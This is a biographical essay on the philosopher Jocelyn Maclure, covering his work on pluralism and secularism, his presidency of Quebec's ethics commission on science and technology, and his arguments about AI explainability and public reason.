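# Jocelyn Maclure: a professional biography, from Université Laval to McGill's Jarislowsky Chair

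## Education, Université Laval and the work on pluralism and secularism (to 2017)

Jocelyn Maclure (born 1973) is a Canadian philosopher who works on ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. He is a professor at McGill University in Montreal and holds its Stephen A. Jarislowsky Chair in Human Nature and Technology, according to McGill University's *Jocelyn Maclure*. A longer McGill profile lists him as an adjunct professor at Université Laval, in Quebec City, since 2022. From 2017 to 2024 he was president of the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, which advises the Quebec government on the ethics of science and technology.

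Maclure's work on AI came later in his career. In its short biography *Jocelyn Maclure*, the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences describes a philosopher first known for moral, political and legal work. For about twenty years, his main question was how people with lasting disagreements about religion, identity and the good life can live under common institutions.

### Education

Maclure took a BA at Laval in 1997. Guy Laforest, a mentor there, encouraged him to study at the University of Victoria, in British Columbia, under James Tully, a political philosopher of cultural diversity and citizenship. Maclure's master's thesis, *Identity, subjectivity and politics* (1999), started from the claim, then common in the humanities, that people no longer have a single identity fixed by nation, faith or social rank, but several that can conflict. Some postmodern writers concluded that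 notions such as authenticity and personal narrative were no longer useful. Maclure kept these notions but defined them more loosely. He argued that people compose their life stories from partial allegiances, in dialogue with others, and work out who they are as situations arise.

In the thesis, Maclure then drew a political conclusion from the late writings of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He reasoned that if identities are plural and unsettled, citizens will form temporary associations to change a particular practice, and political freedom will lie in their capacity to test their society's rules and conventions. He called this "agonic" democracy, from the Greek word for a contest, and admitted that his reading went against most of the scholarship on Foucault.

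Maclure did his doctorate in the Department of Politics at the University of Southampton under David Owen, whose interpretation of Foucault he had already used in Victoria. He submitted his thesis in July 2003, by which time he had published his first book, on Quebec.

### *Quebec Identity*

The book grew out of an article from the Victoria years, *Authenticités québécoises. Le Québec et la fragmentation contemporaine de l'identité* (Maclure 1998), in which Maclure criticized two camps. The first was nationalists who believed in an authentic way of being a Quebecer, which they located in the trauma of the British conquest, in a French inheritance, or in being an American who happens to speak French. Maclure objected that anyone who can define the true Quebecer can also say who fails to qualify. He granted that most of these nationalists did not reason from blood or ancestry and that newcomers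 could in principle meet their cultural standard, but newcomers were still required to meet it. The second camp was cosmopolitan critics, such as the writer Régine Robin, who wanted a politics of individual rights and universal principles. Maclure thought their diagnosis was partly right but that they too prescribed an identity in advance.

*Récits identitaires* followed in 2000. The College of the Holy Cross catalogue dates the English version, *Quebec Identity*, to 2003. McGill's list of Maclure's books gives 2000 for the English title, but that is the date of the French original. Peter Feldstein translated the book and the philosopher Charles Taylor wrote a foreword, according to the Quebec Writers' Federation. The English edition has additional references and a glossary.

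The political scientist Lucille Beaudry reviewed the French edition chapter by chapter in *Maclure, Jocelyn, Récits identitaires, Le Québec à l'épreuve du pluralisme* (Beaudry, 2001). By her account, the book opens with a "melancholic" story, found in work from the historians of the Montreal School to the essayist Pierre Vallières, in which the Conquest of 1760 subordinated French Canadians and Quebec has yet to reach maturity. Laforest and the historian Jocelyn Létourneau treat Quebecers' ambivalence between loyalties, which the melancholics see as a sickness, as a fact to understand and live with. The third chapter covers the anti-nationalists, chiefly Pierre Trudeau, for whom the state owes rights to individuals and should stay neutral between communities. In the last chapter, Maclure himself asks how a pluralist political community with a French-speaking majority can endure in North America,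 and answers with a democratic ethos of dialogue.

Beaudry found that solution unclear but credited its openness. The criticism is fair but limited. An ethos of dialogue doesn't settle a language law or a constitutional status, but Maclure deliberately left such questions open. The doctoral thesis he was writing at the time argues for emphasizing the practice of citizenship and placing very little weight on its end-results.

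### Reasonable pluralism and public reason

*Disenchantment and Democracy* (Maclure, 2003) starts from the premise that once a society no longer agrees on a sacred text or a natural order that could settle political questions, either someone imposes authority by force or citizens settle those questions among themselves. The American philosopher John Rawls had given an influential account of how citizens might do that, and two of his ideas recur in Maclure's writing up to the papers on AI.

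The starting point is what Rawls called reasonable pluralism. In free societies, people who reason sincerely and well hold many religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that contradict one another. Rawls regarded this disagreement as the normal result of people using their reason under free institutions, rather than a defect that better education or longer debate would cure. Nobody should therefore expect everyone to accept one doctrine.

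Rawls's response is the idea of public reason. Some decisions bind everyone, so citizens owe one another reasons for them that people with different worldviews can accept. Take a law that closes shops on Sundays. A legislator might defend it by saying that shop workers need a day of rest that no employer can take away. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist may disagree about whether the law is a good way to secure that rest, but each can see the need for rest as a reason. If the legislator says instead that God commanded rest on the Sabbath, this gives a reason only to people who already believe it.

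Rawls later softened the rule with what he called the proviso, which allows citizens to bring religious reasons into political debate at any time, as long as they also offer sufficient public reasons in due course. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which each citizen finds grounds within their own doctrine to support the same political conception of justice.

Maclure accepted the pluralism but rejected the restriction to public reasons. He criticized a test that Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had both adapted from Kant, under which a claim belongs in public argument only if everyone concerned could in principle endorse it. He objected that speakers would have to detach themselves from the background that gives their claims much of their sense, and he doubted that the test could produce agreement. Reasonable people differ about justice for the same reasons they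 differ about religion, so a debate restricted to public reasons will still end in disagreement, and those whose claims are excluded may become alienated from the community that the rules were meant to hold together. He therefore proposed dropping the distinction between public and non-public reasons. Everyone affected by a rule should be able to help shape it and to reopen it later, but legitimacy does not require that they all agree.

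Maclure conceded that the proviso made Rawls's theory more persuasive, but thought it only postponed the moment at which religious reasons must give way. A harder objection is that, without some filter on reasons, a majority could legislate its faith. Maclure answered that the rule of law is already in tension with the popular will and protects the individual, so philosophers need not also restrict the reasons people offer. This answer has force but is incomplete, because judges and legislators have to interpret constitutional protections, and a minority that loses the dispute over interpretation will want to know what kind of reason decided it.

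The thesis ended with a case study of Aboriginal politics in Canada, in which Maclure argued for approaching justice as a question of the political relationship between Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal peoples rather than in legal terms. He returned to the Kantian test in a 2006 article in *Philosophy and Social Criticism*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, both legitimacy and civic integration depend on a form of public reasoning quite different from the ones Rawls and Habermas proposed.

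### Laval and the argument about recognition

Maclure joined Laval's Faculty of Philosophy in about 2004, judging by McGill's statement that he spent 17 years there. He had tenure by the time he left for McGill in 2021, a move that Leiter Reports announced in *Maclure from Laval to McGill* (2021). In his early years at Laval, he also helped found *Les Cahiers du 27 juin*, a magazine of public debate, and became its editor-in-chief (Quebec Writers' Federation, *Jocelyn Maclure*).

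In *Beyond Recognition and Asymmetry*, Maclure (2005) cited the magazine, then still new, and *Quebec Identity* as sources for his approach to the province. This short paper is more definite than the book. It responded to a side deal on health care that Ottawa and Quebec had signed in September 2004. Commentators saw the deal as an example of "asymmetrical federalism", meaning that one province holds powers the others lack. Maclure pointed out that health was already a provincial matter, so Quebec had gained no special power. He argued that Quebec needed room to pursue its own development, and that a flexible federation could provide it by offering every province the same arrangements and letting each decide whether to take them up.

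Maclure's constitutional point rested on a disagreement with Taylor's theory of recognition. Taylor held that people's sense of themselves depends partly on how others see them, and that refusing them recognition harms them. If so, Quebec's self-image should still be damaged, because Canada never recognized its distinct status in the constitution. Maclure suggested that it was not, because Quebecers had changed their sense of themselves by acting, without waiting for anyone's acknowledgment, during the Quiet Revolution, the transformation of Quebec that began in the 1960s. He concluded that the lack of recognition was no longer a strong argument for independence. The only strong argument left was that Ottawa was excessively limiting Quebec's capacity to develop. This conclusion depends on the psychological claim, which Maclure put forward as a conjecture and which the paper does not support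 with any survey or historical study.

### Secularism and freedom of conscience

Maclure's work moved from identity towards religion. In 2005 he published in the French journal *Cités* on "reasonable accommodation", the adjustment of a general rule for people whose convictions or circumstances it would otherwise burden. He then served as expert-analyst for the Bouchard-Taylor Commission, Quebec's inquiry into cultural and religious accommodations, chaired by Gérard Bouchard and Charles Taylor.

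He then wrote *Secularism and Freedom of Conscience* with Taylor, which Harvard University Press published in 2011 and which has since appeared in more than ten languages. Under secularism, or *laïcité* in the Quebec debates, a state stays neutral between religions and other deep convictions. Maclure and Taylor give it two main principles, equal respect and freedom of conscience. According to the summary on PhilPeople, they claim that secularism, properly understood, may be the only path to religious and philosophical freedom.

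The choice of principles affects how one argues about particular rules. Equal respect rules out closing shops on Sunday because God commands it, since the state would then be treating the law as belonging to believers rather than to all citizens. If freedom of conscience is also a principle of secularism, then a rule that restricts someone's religious practice compromises one of secularism's own principles, and its defenders cannot justify it just by invoking the neutrality of the state.

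Maclure also came to think that theories of minority culture, the field of his first book, were poorly suited to disputes about religion in the public sphere. In a 2015 commentary on *Equal Recognition*, by the political theorist Alan Patten, he praised the book but raised this objection to "liberal culturalism", which defends minority rights on liberal grounds.

How far the state should protect conscience is a difficult question in medicine, and Maclure knew such cases well from co-chairing two expert panels on medical assistance in dying. The bioethicists Udo Schuklenk and Ricardo Smalling argued that health professionals should have no right to conscientious objection. They said that nobody can check whether a conviction is true or whether the person who professes it is sincere, and that even a limited right to refuse will inevitably harm patients' rights. Maclure and Isabelle Dumont replied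 in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2017. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, their main criticism was that Schuklenk and Smalling had not derived their position from a broader reflection on the issue.

That reply addresses the first argument most directly. Courts and employers assess sincerity imperfectly in many other settings, and a theory of why conscience deserves protection would establish how much imperfection to tolerate. The argument about patients is harder to answer because it depends partly on whether a patient refused by one physician can in fact find another in time. In 2019 Maclure co-authored a qualitative study of Quebec physicians who object to medical assistance in dying, which was already available to patients in the province under certain conditions.

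### Reason, values and the mind

*Retrouver la raison*, which might be translated as "recovering reason", came out in 2016 with the subtitle *Essais de philosophie publique*. Maclure had discussed the place of such work in a doctoral thesis thirteen years earlier, writing that philosophers who enter a public debate have no special civic standing and must persuade like everyone else.

Maclure was meanwhile doing more technical work on questions that his political writing had left in the background, including what values are. In a 2018 article in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, he defended a version of what the philosopher Sharon Street calls Humean constructivism. Constructivists hold that values depend on the attitudes of beings who value things, whereas moral realists hold that values exist independently of those attitudes. Kantian constructivists add that reason alone commits every agent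 to certain values; Humeans deny this and start from the attitudes people happen to have. Maclure accepted that evolution had helped to form those attitudes, but wanted a fuller account of what people work out between them. His preference for Hume over Kant is consistent with his earlier criticism of the Kantian test in public reason.

Also in 2018, Maclure turned to the philosophy of mind in his introduction to *Neo-Existentialism*, a book by the German philosopher Markus Gabriel. The introduction is titled "Reasonable Naturalism and the Humanistic Resistance to Reductionism". According to the publisher's summary on PhilPeople, Gabriel is antinaturalist throughout and rejects any theory on which the best natural science could fully account for the human mind. Maclure's title keeps the word "naturalism" but qualifies it, which suggests that he did not fully share Gabriel's view. McGill University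 says that Maclure's work on AI and the end of life led to his interest in the mind-body problem. The influence could have run both ways, because the dates are close. He published a newspaper article on AI ethics in November 2017, and his first academic paper on AI came out in 2019.

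## President of Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology (2017 to 2024)

On 17 January 2017 the Quebec government appointed Maclure president of the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie. He remained a professor at Laval and did the job part-time. The Commission's agenda in these years included several problems that he later wrote about as a philosopher, such as biased algorithms, opaque decisions and the effects of automation on workers.

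### What the Commission can do

The Commission exists under the law on Quebec's ministry of higher education, research, science and technology, whose relevant sections appear in the Commission's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2023-2024* (2024). Its role is to advise the minister on any ethical question connected with science and technology, and to encourage the public to think about such questions. The minister can submit questions, and the Commission can also choose its own. In 2023-24 its online bulletins covered topics as varied as deepfakes, amateur biology labs and the creation of human eggs and sperm in a laboratory. The Commission may publish its conclusions once it has informed the minister. This freedom matters a good deal because the Commission cannot make regulations or penalize anyone and can only persuade.

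The government appoints all thirteen members of the Commission, including the president, for terms of up to three years, with no more than two terms in a row. Members need expertise in ethics and come from university and industrial research, professional practice and civil society. They meet in private. The president runs the Commission, directs its staff and breaks ties. *Décret 502-2020* (2020), in the Gazette officielle du Québec, limited Maclure to 130 days of work a year. The Commission's small staff included five ethics advisers for most of 2023-24, and its total spending that year was about $771,000.

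A McGill page gives conflicting dates for Maclure's presidency. Its list of appointments has "2017-", with no end date, while its biographical text has 2017 to 2024. Official documents support the 2024 end date. The government renewed his term for three years on 6 May 2020, and members stay after their terms expire until they are replaced, so he could continue after May 2023. He was still president on 7 December 2023, when he took part in a Radio-Canada broadcast on AI. By 31 March 2024, Luc Bégin, a philosopher at Laval, held the post.

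The Commission calls its formal advice "opinions", and its ethics advisers do most of the work of preparing them. For the 2021 opinion on AI and employment, the adviser David Rocheleau-Houle did the research and writing. A working committee with outside members from economics, industrial relations, political science and robotics assisted him, and four other readers critiqued the text before the Commission adopted it. Interested groups could also contribute. The FTQ, a large union federation, gave the Commission its view in *Pour une transition numérique juste des milieux de travail* (2020). Maclure's name appears on the committee list and under the covering letter to the minister, but the opinion and its recommendations are collective work.

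In a guide for public officials, *L'utilisation de l'information scientifique par les décideurs publics*, the Commission argued that scientists should have the last word on the state of knowledge in their field. Elected officials should make the decisions and answer for them, and citizens should have a real chance to influence the result. Maclure had earlier taken a similar view of philosophers in public debate, although the president of an advisory body has access to a minister that other citizens lack.

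### The Montreal Declaration and the first writings on AI

Maclure's first newspaper article on the subject, "Montreal can be at the forefront of ethical reflection on artificial intelligence" (headline translated), appeared in *Le Devoir* on 2 November 2017. The next day, a group based at the Université de Montréal launched the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, a statement of ethical principles. Maclure served on the declaration's scientific committee, according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences.

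The organizers drafted a declaration based on seven values and then took it to the public, with more than 500 people taking part. The online edition of the Déclaration de Montréal (2023) describes workshops in which participants first considered which principles a declaration should contain. They then imagined how ethical problems might arise over the next few years in health care, the justice system, smart cities, education and work. The organizers presented the final text as the starting point of an open conversation. Maclure had defended this sort of procedure in his political philosophy. However, a declaration has the obvious weakness that companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

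In *Le nouvel âge de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Maclure and Marie-Noëlle Saint-Pierre, an ethics adviser at the Commission, surveyed the ethical issues of AI for a scholarly audience. They covered bias and discrimination, the "black box" problem of decisions that nobody can interpret, consent and privacy, and a possible upheaval in the labour market. That spring the Commission also helped organize a public lecture in Quebec City by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, followed by a discussion with Maclure. Université Laval's announcement, *Où mènera l'intelligence artificielle*, gave the event a title that included the phrase "between fears and hopes". Maclure published his first paper on AI as sole author in 2019.

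### Advice during the pandemic

In April 2020, Université Laval offered journalists interviews with Maclure on ethical questions raised by COVID-19, such as whether people should report neighbours who broke health rules and what to think of technology that tracks people's movements (*Les enjeux éthiques soulevés par la COVID-19*, 2020). The Commission also had to quickly assess mobile apps that trace contacts between infected people and others. It published its report, *Les enjeux éthiques de l'utilisation d'une application mobile de traçage des contacts* (2020), by Cliche and Torrès-Parent, the same year. The provincial government first rejected such an app after hearing from experts, opposition parties and civil society, but reversed its decision about six weeks later, as infections rose again.

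Maclure's article in *La Presse* on 19 May 2020 was headlined "Entre le technosolutionnisme et le catastrophisme". Technosolutionism is the belief that a technical device can fix a social problem, and catastrophism is the expectation of disaster. A headline is weak evidence of what an article argues, but Maclure expressed a similar view in his letter to the minister in June 2021, where he set aside "hyperbolic" and highly speculative views about AI and automation. The headline also fits the deflationary view he had set out in a 2019 academic paper. In his opening message to the Commission's *Plan stratégique 2021-2026*, he wrote that Quebecers had come to know ethical dilemmas intimately during the pandemic, and that the Commission meant to build on what they had learned.

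He did similar work outside AI. He co-chaired the two panels on medical assistance in dying and wrote a chapter on advance requests for it with Naïma Hamrouni, another member of the Commission. McGill University dates the chapter to 2025. In *The Case for the Vaccine Passport* (2022), Maclure and Bisson responded to critics who opposed the passport because they thought the state should treat all citizens alike. They raised the "levelling-down" objection, that equality is a poor reason to make some people worse off when nobody gains. They accepted the passport only if it was temporary, interfered as little as possible with fundamental rights and left everyone access to essential public services. Their reply works if the alternative is to keep restrictions on everybody, but it is weaker if the government could safely lift them for all.

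### AI and work

The Commission studied the effects of AI on work through most of Maclure's presidency. It published a discussion paper in 2019 and an opinion, *Les effets de l'intelligence artificielle sur le monde du travail* (Rocheleau-Houle, 2021). Because many organizations were already publishing on AI ethics in general, the Commission limited itself to social justice, asking whether AI would make work more precarious and incomes more unequal, and what Quebec should do about it.

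The Commission expected automation to eliminate some jobs and create others, but thought changes within existing jobs could matter at least as much. It saw AI mainly as an amplifier of existing inequalities, because it could add to the number of people with insecure work or wages too low to live on while making others very rich. This raised questions of distributive justice, about who receives the gains and who bears the risks, and of justice at work, about whether employees have a say when an employer brings in the technology.

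The opinion contains eleven recommendations, some of them conditional. If AI turned out to increase inequality and insecurity, the Commission said, Quebec should raise its tax credit for low-paid workers and revise its tax policy to pay for more redistribution. Whether or not this happened, the Commission wanted better statistics on AI's effects, more generous income support, easier access to training, and labour standards that protect gig workers and others in non-standard jobs. It also asked the province to press Ottawa to bring these workers into employment insurance automatically. It said the government should consider giving employees a right to participate in technological change at work.

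This was a sensible way to give advice under uncertainty, particularly in 2021, before ChatGPT. But the conditional recommendations don't specify how large an increase in inequality should trigger a response, or how anyone would show that AI had caused it. A government that wanted to wait could always ask for more data, and collecting it was the Commission's first recommendation.

Another opinion, dated 15 November 2023, dealt with algorithmic management, the use of software to supervise workers, select job candidates, evaluate performance or assign tasks and shifts. The Commission acknowledged that such software could raise productivity, but warned that it can widen an existing imbalance of power, because employers learn a great deal about employees, who may know little about how the software evaluates them. It also warned of heavier surveillance, discriminatory decisions and harm to workers'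 autonomy and well-being. The Commission advised policymakers on how to regulate these tools and urged employers and unions to discuss their introduction on more equal terms.

The Commission reported a "usefulness rate" of 80% for its work with public decision-makers in 2023-24. That figure came from a survey after a single talk, which Maclure and the adviser François Boucher gave at a conference for employees of Hydro-Québec, the public electricity company. Of the more than 200 people who attended, 81 answered, giving an average mark of 8 out of 10. The survey shows that the audience liked the talk, but it is almost no evidence of influence on government policy. Better evidence is that Quebec's innovation council, in a 2024 report, explicitly encouraged the government to carry out the Commission's recommendations on algorithmic management.

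### Health care and higher education

In August 2023 the Commission published an opinion on what the health system would need before it could use AI well. Many hospitals and clinics had outdated or unsuitable computer systems, and Quebec did not have enough varied, good-quality data to train AI systems and check them where staff would use them. The Commission therefore urged the government to prioritize the health network's digital transformation, which could bring major benefits with or without AI. Its recommendations covered data, infrastructure, information systems, governance and the risk of widening health inequalities.

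The Commission submitted a brief on a health-information bill in January 2023, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2022-2023*. After the bill became law, the health ministry asked the Commission to join a working group on the regulations that would govern researchers' access to health data. This influence was modest, but it gave the Commission, which could not make binding rules itself, a part in drafting them.

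The Commission's work on generative AI in higher education began under Maclure and ended under Bégin. In May 2023 the Commission proposed a joint study to the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation, which advises the government on education. The two bodies formed an expert committee and consulted universities and colleges about the ethical and teaching problems that tools such as ChatGPT raised. They published their opinion, with 20 recommendations to the government, in April 2024.

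### *Prêt pour l'IA* and its aftermath

The largest public exercise of these years was a collective study of how to govern AI, which the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council, to lead in April 2023. The council brought together nearly 250 experts, received more than 420 responses to a public questionnaire and held a forum for about 1,500 people. Maclure led one of the study's six themes with Lyse Langlois, of an observatory on the social impacts of AI, and Sophie Fallaha, of a Montreal centre of expertise on AI. Their group studied AI's effects on democracy, the environment, and arts and culture. The Commission ran workshops with experts for the group and helped write two background reports.

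The council submitted its final report on 5 February 2024. *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) made two main recommendations on legislation. The first was that Quebec start work without delay on a framework law for AI covering both government and business, with obligations that depend on the severity of the risk. The law would set out principles like those of the Montreal Declaration and could turn them into rights. Transparency, for example, could become a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system rather than a person. The second was that an authority independent of the executive enforce the law, recommend and draft regulations, and run a permanent forum that includes civil society.

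This proposal addresses the weakness of a voluntary declaration and goes beyond what the Commission could offer, since the new authority would have supervisory powers. It fits the institutional turn that Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel later proposed for AI ethics as a whole. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also called for a rapid overhaul of labour law. On the subjects that Maclure's group had studied, they wanted Quebec's election agency to be better able to deal with AI-generated disinformation and asked for action to make French-language and Indigenous works easier to find on streaming platforms.

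The union federation CSN broadly welcomed the report and called for a framework law as soon as possible, with workers and their unions at the centre of the process. The government's documented response began with its own administration. The report had proposed a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use. In *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible*, the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique announced that public bodies would have to declare their AI projects. These declarations give the ministry the information it needs for a register, but citizens gain little unless they can consult the register. The government also said that its 2024 to 2026 AI measures for the public service reflected the report's recommendations.

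Progress on workplaces was slower. After the labour ministry held a consultation, the minister, Jean Boulet, asked a labour advisory committee for its views on AI at work. The committee delivered its opinion, CCTM (2026), on 9 April 2026, almost five years after the Commission had recommended modernizing labour standards. These steps are administrative measures and further consultation, and none is the framework law that the innovation council had put first. In March 2026, two years after Maclure had left, the Commission took up one of the themes from his working group and adopted *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle pour l'intégrité électorale* (2026), an opinion on the risks of AI for elections and public debate.

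## The first papers on AI: hype, explanation and fairness (2019 to 2022)

### The deflationary view

Researchers call a period of optimism and heavy investment in AI a "spring", and the disappointment that tends to follow a "winter". The field has gone through several such cycles since the 1950s, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). Maclure's first paper on AI as sole author, *The new AI spring* (Maclure, 2020), appeared during the latest spring. It was a four-page opinion column, published online in 2019 and in print the next year, that defended "a deflationary view", as its subtitle puts it. Maclure gave a sober estimate of what AI was and would soon become, and doubted that machines with general, humanlike intelligence were close. He was also cautious about the effects AI was already having.

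He cited the best-known books on the other side, including Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which take seriously the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. He also cited the classic sceptic, Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) held that people understand situations through bodily skill and everyday know-how that nobody could write down as rules. The column is too short to develop an argument like Dreyfus's, but Maclure's scepticism lasted. McGill University's *Academic Publications* lists a later chapter by him, in an Italian volume on Charles Taylor, whose title translates as "Scepticism about strong AI". Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed machine would really have a mind.

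The deflationary view has held up poorly as a forecast. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write and test software for hours, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mitchell's 2021 list of technologies that had proved harder than expected included self-driving cars and conversational companions, and people now use both every day. Dreyfus's argument doesn't support the forecast, because he was criticizing programs made of explicit rules, and today's systems learn from examples. Whether such systems understand anything is still an open question.

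The advice to attend to present harms doesn't depend on the forecast that general AI is remote, because a model that wrongly denies someone a loan does the same damage whether superintelligence is five years away or fifty. But the forecast was a reason to make controlling general AI a low priority, and that reason is now much weaker.

Maclure took a similar approach to employment. With David Rocheleau-Houle, who had written the Commission's opinion on AI and work, he published "Will artificial intelligence lead to more unfairness?" in the magazine Policy Options on 23 September 2021. They repeated the opinion's warning about inequality and added that most studies, including some on Canada, did not predict mass unemployment, but that this was no reason to overlook job losses in particular fields.

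### The chapter with Stuart Russell

In 2021 Maclure also published a chapter with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. McGill University lists it as "AI for Humanity: The Global Challenges", eleven pages in a Springer volume on responsible AI. As the title indicates, the chapter treated AI as a challenge for all of humanity, a broader scope than that of Maclure's work for the Quebec government.

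Russell and Maclure emphasize different problems in their separate writings. Russell is a leading figure in value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In "The Purpose Put into the Machine", an essay Maclure had cited in his 2019 column, Russell warned that a machine pursuing a fixed objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, because people rarely state everything they care about. His remedy is to design machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Maclure's papers from these years are mostly about the organizations that use the machines and what they owe to the people affected. The two concerns overlap in practice. If an agency trains a benefits model only to reduce fraud, the model may do so by turning away honest claimants, and the agency then has to answer for the harm caused by a badly stated objective.

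### Why neural networks are hard to explain

Explainability is the degree to which people can be told, in terms they understand, why an AI system produced a given output. Deep neural networks, the basis of most recent progress in AI, are hard to explain in this sense. They consist of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit known examples.

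Engineers can look up every one of these operations, but Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that there are too many to survey and that no single calculation has a meaning a person could state. For example, no weight stands for "owes three months' rent". Engineers therefore know in general how the network works, but not why it refused one applicant and accepted another.

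*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) retells a much-cited medical example that shows why this matters. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in its training data, but only because hospitals had given those patients especially aggressive treatment. A doctor who relied on the model to decide whom to discharge would have sent home people who badly needed intensive care. Anyone who knows about lungs could catch that mistake, but the developers worried more about errors of the same kind that nobody would recognize.

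One technical remedy for an opaque model is to use a simpler one whose factors people can read. Another is to build a simpler program that approximates the opaque model and estimates which inputs mattered most. Critics object that these after-the-fact accounts may be rationalizations, a complaint that *Justifiability and AI* takes up.

### From public reason to a legal duty

Maclure's main paper of the period, "AI, Explainability and Public Reason" (*Minds and Machines*, 2021), used public reason, Rawls's standard for justifying decisions that bind everyone, to defend a specific law. Binns had already proposed using public reason to hold algorithms to account in "Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason" (2017).

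Maclure reasoned that an organization that makes decisions affecting people's rights, wellbeing and opportunities owes those people a justification, even if it automates the decisions. But an organization that doesn't know why its system refused someone can't justify the refusal. He concluded that the law should require organizations that automate such decisions to show that they can explain and justify them. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he calls this a "strong explainability requirement".

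The organization, rather than the software, has a duty to explain and justify a refusal. It must say what led to the refusal, for example that the applicant's postcode lowered the score, and show that this was a good reason, which may be impossible for a postcode. Maclure thought that social and institutional solutions were also available, and often more trustworthy than technical ones, and he did not insist that engineers make every algorithm interpretable.

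The appeal to Rawls is surprising, because Maclure had spent years criticizing him. The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes citizens from the institutions that have power over them. His early work objected to restricting what citizens may say in a debate, whereas the 2021 paper requires a government department or a bank to give reasons to the person it has turned down, who doesn't have to set aside any convictions.

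Maclure's argument is stronger for public agencies than for private firms such as a bank. Rawls developed public reason mainly for a society's basic political questions and for the officials and citizens who settle them, and a company choosing its customers doesn't obviously owe the same kind of justification as a court. To cover private firms, the argument also needs the premise that losing a loan or a job can affect someone's life as seriously as an official decision does. That premise is plausible for the largest lenders and employers but less so for a small shop.

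### The argument from the limitations of the human mind

Opponents of such a law say that it holds machines to a standard that people fail to meet, which Maclure calls the argument from the limitations of the human mind. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from the actual causes. Doctors rely on hunches, and prescribed lithium for years without knowing how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Adams quotes, considers the opacity of machine learning "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". If patients and citizens accept opaque human judgment, it seems inconsistent to reject an opaque machine that is at least as accurate.

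Maclure replies that this argument has an "atomistic bias" because it compares a single brain with a single neural network and finds both opaque. But a judge doesn't decide alone. The judge hears both sides and publishes reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if the reasons are bad. What went on in the judge's head matters less because the written reasons have to justify the ruling. Institutions of this kind make human reasoning more open and reliable than that of any one person.

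Suppose a caseworker refuses Anna's claim for housing benefit and tells her by letter that her savings are over the limit. Perhaps the caseworker was tired or disliked her accent, but Anna can still answer the stated reason by showing that the money in her account was a loan she has since repaid. A supervisor can check the bank statement, and a tribunal can decide whether borrowed money counts as savings.

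Suppose an opaque model rejects Anna's claim. The letter gives her score, 0.41, and the score the agency requires, 0.5. Anna doesn't know whether the loan affected the result, so she has nothing to correct. The supervisor sees the same number. At the tribunal, the agency can prove that the model is right in 94% of past cases, but those cases concern other people. The agency could solve the problem without explaining how the model works, by having a caseworker examine Anna's claim afresh and write a decision that the caseworker must defend.

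Other philosophers have defended the same contrast. Adams argues that the norms and training of the profession can explain a clinician's decision even when the clinician can't. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give, which AI explanation tools don't do. But the reply describes institutions at their best. Many claimants never appeal, and employers often reject applicants without giving a reason. Where nobody checks the human decision, an opaque model may be no worse, and it would be better to conclude that both need more scrutiny.

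### Can testing take the place of explanation?

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most direct challenge to Maclure, accepting his point about institutions and using it against him. The paper observes that medicine already has institutions for deciding when to trust something that nobody fully understands. A new tool may have to pass clinical trials overseen by an ethics board, and then a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness. A public health system may assess it again before paying for it, and doctors must follow professional guidelines in using it. On this argument, checks that can justify prescribing lithium, which nobody fully understands, can also justify using an opaque AI system that has passed them.

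Da Silva sees two ways to read the demand for public reason. It might require knowledge of how the AI works, a standard medicine has never met for its drugs. Or it might require good reasons for allowing the AI to be used, such as a strong record in trials. A strict explainability rule would also deny patients the benefit of some of the most accurate systems, because these are the least explainable. In Da Silva's example, a tool performs well for years across diverse populations, but an explanation program gives a bizarre account of what drove its recommendations. Da Silva would investigate further but leave the tool on the market. Da Silva limits this defence to AI with at least relatively low risks and calls for regular outside audits.

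This objection is strong where an independent fact determines whether the system is right. A biopsy can show whether a scan-reading system found a real tumour, and most patients care more about that than about how the system found it. Anna's entitlement to the benefit, by contrast, depends on how a rule applies to her circumstances, and no later test will show whether the decision was right. A good average record gives the agency a reason to use the model, but it doesn't explain why Anna was refused. Da Silva extends the argument to health care rationing, where it is less convincing for the same reason, since a patient at the bottom of a waiting list has a complaint about that particular ranking.

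A Rawlsian argument also supports Da Silva's side. Rawls held that if institutions are just and apply their rules consistently, the results are just too, without anyone having to assess each one. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) apply this to algorithms in *Transparency as design publicity*. They argue that an organization could justify even an inscrutable model by publishing the goals it designed the system to meet and evidence that the system meets them. Public reason alone therefore doesn't settle how much explanation people are owed. Maclure also needs the claim that individuals are entitled to reasons about their own case.

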